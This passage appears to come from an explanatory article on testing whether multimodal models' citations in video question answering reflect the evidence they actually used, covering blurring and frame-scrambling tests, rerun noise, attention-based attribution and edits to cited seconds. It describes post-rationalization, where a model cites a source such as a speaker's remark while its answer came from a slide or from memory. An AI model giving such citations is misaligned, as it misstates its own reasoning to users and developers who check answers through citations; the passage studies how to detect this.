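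People mark the evidence that would convince them, but a model may rely on something else, such as a caption or a typical setting. The marked evidence can still closely match what a model uses. In *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026), blurring the objects people had marked lowered two models' accuracy on 200 questions far more than blurring other regions did. The match would probably be closer on benchmarks with less repetitive videos.

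Results for single questions are also noisy. With three reruns per condition, AlHamidi and colleagues found no difference between scrambled and intact frames on 372 of 1,258 questions. After ten reruns, 180 of those showed an effect in the expected direction and 70 in the opposite one. Researchers can use the method to compare models over many questions, but it can't reliably show whether a particular citation is faithful.

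### Choosing a measure

If a model takes "March" from the budget slide but cites the engineer's remark, a test of whether the cited source supports the answer, such as MuRGAt, gives credit for the citation, which is the one the resident needs. Only a test of which source the model used can show a developer that the answer came from the slide.

Human-marked evidence is most useful for testing whether a model can locate what people consider relevant. Developers who have access to a model's weights can use attention to identify possible sources with little computation, as long as they have tested it on that model by hiding input. Attention isn't available for models that companies offer only through an online service.

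To estimate how common post-rationalization is in recordings, researchers could start with citations that a judge has accepted, so that wrong citations don't skew the estimate. They could then edit the cited seconds instead of hiding them, for example by changing "positive" to "negative" in both the lecturer's remark and the graph's label. The model's answer should change if it used the lecture, but should still match the usual convention if it relied on memory.
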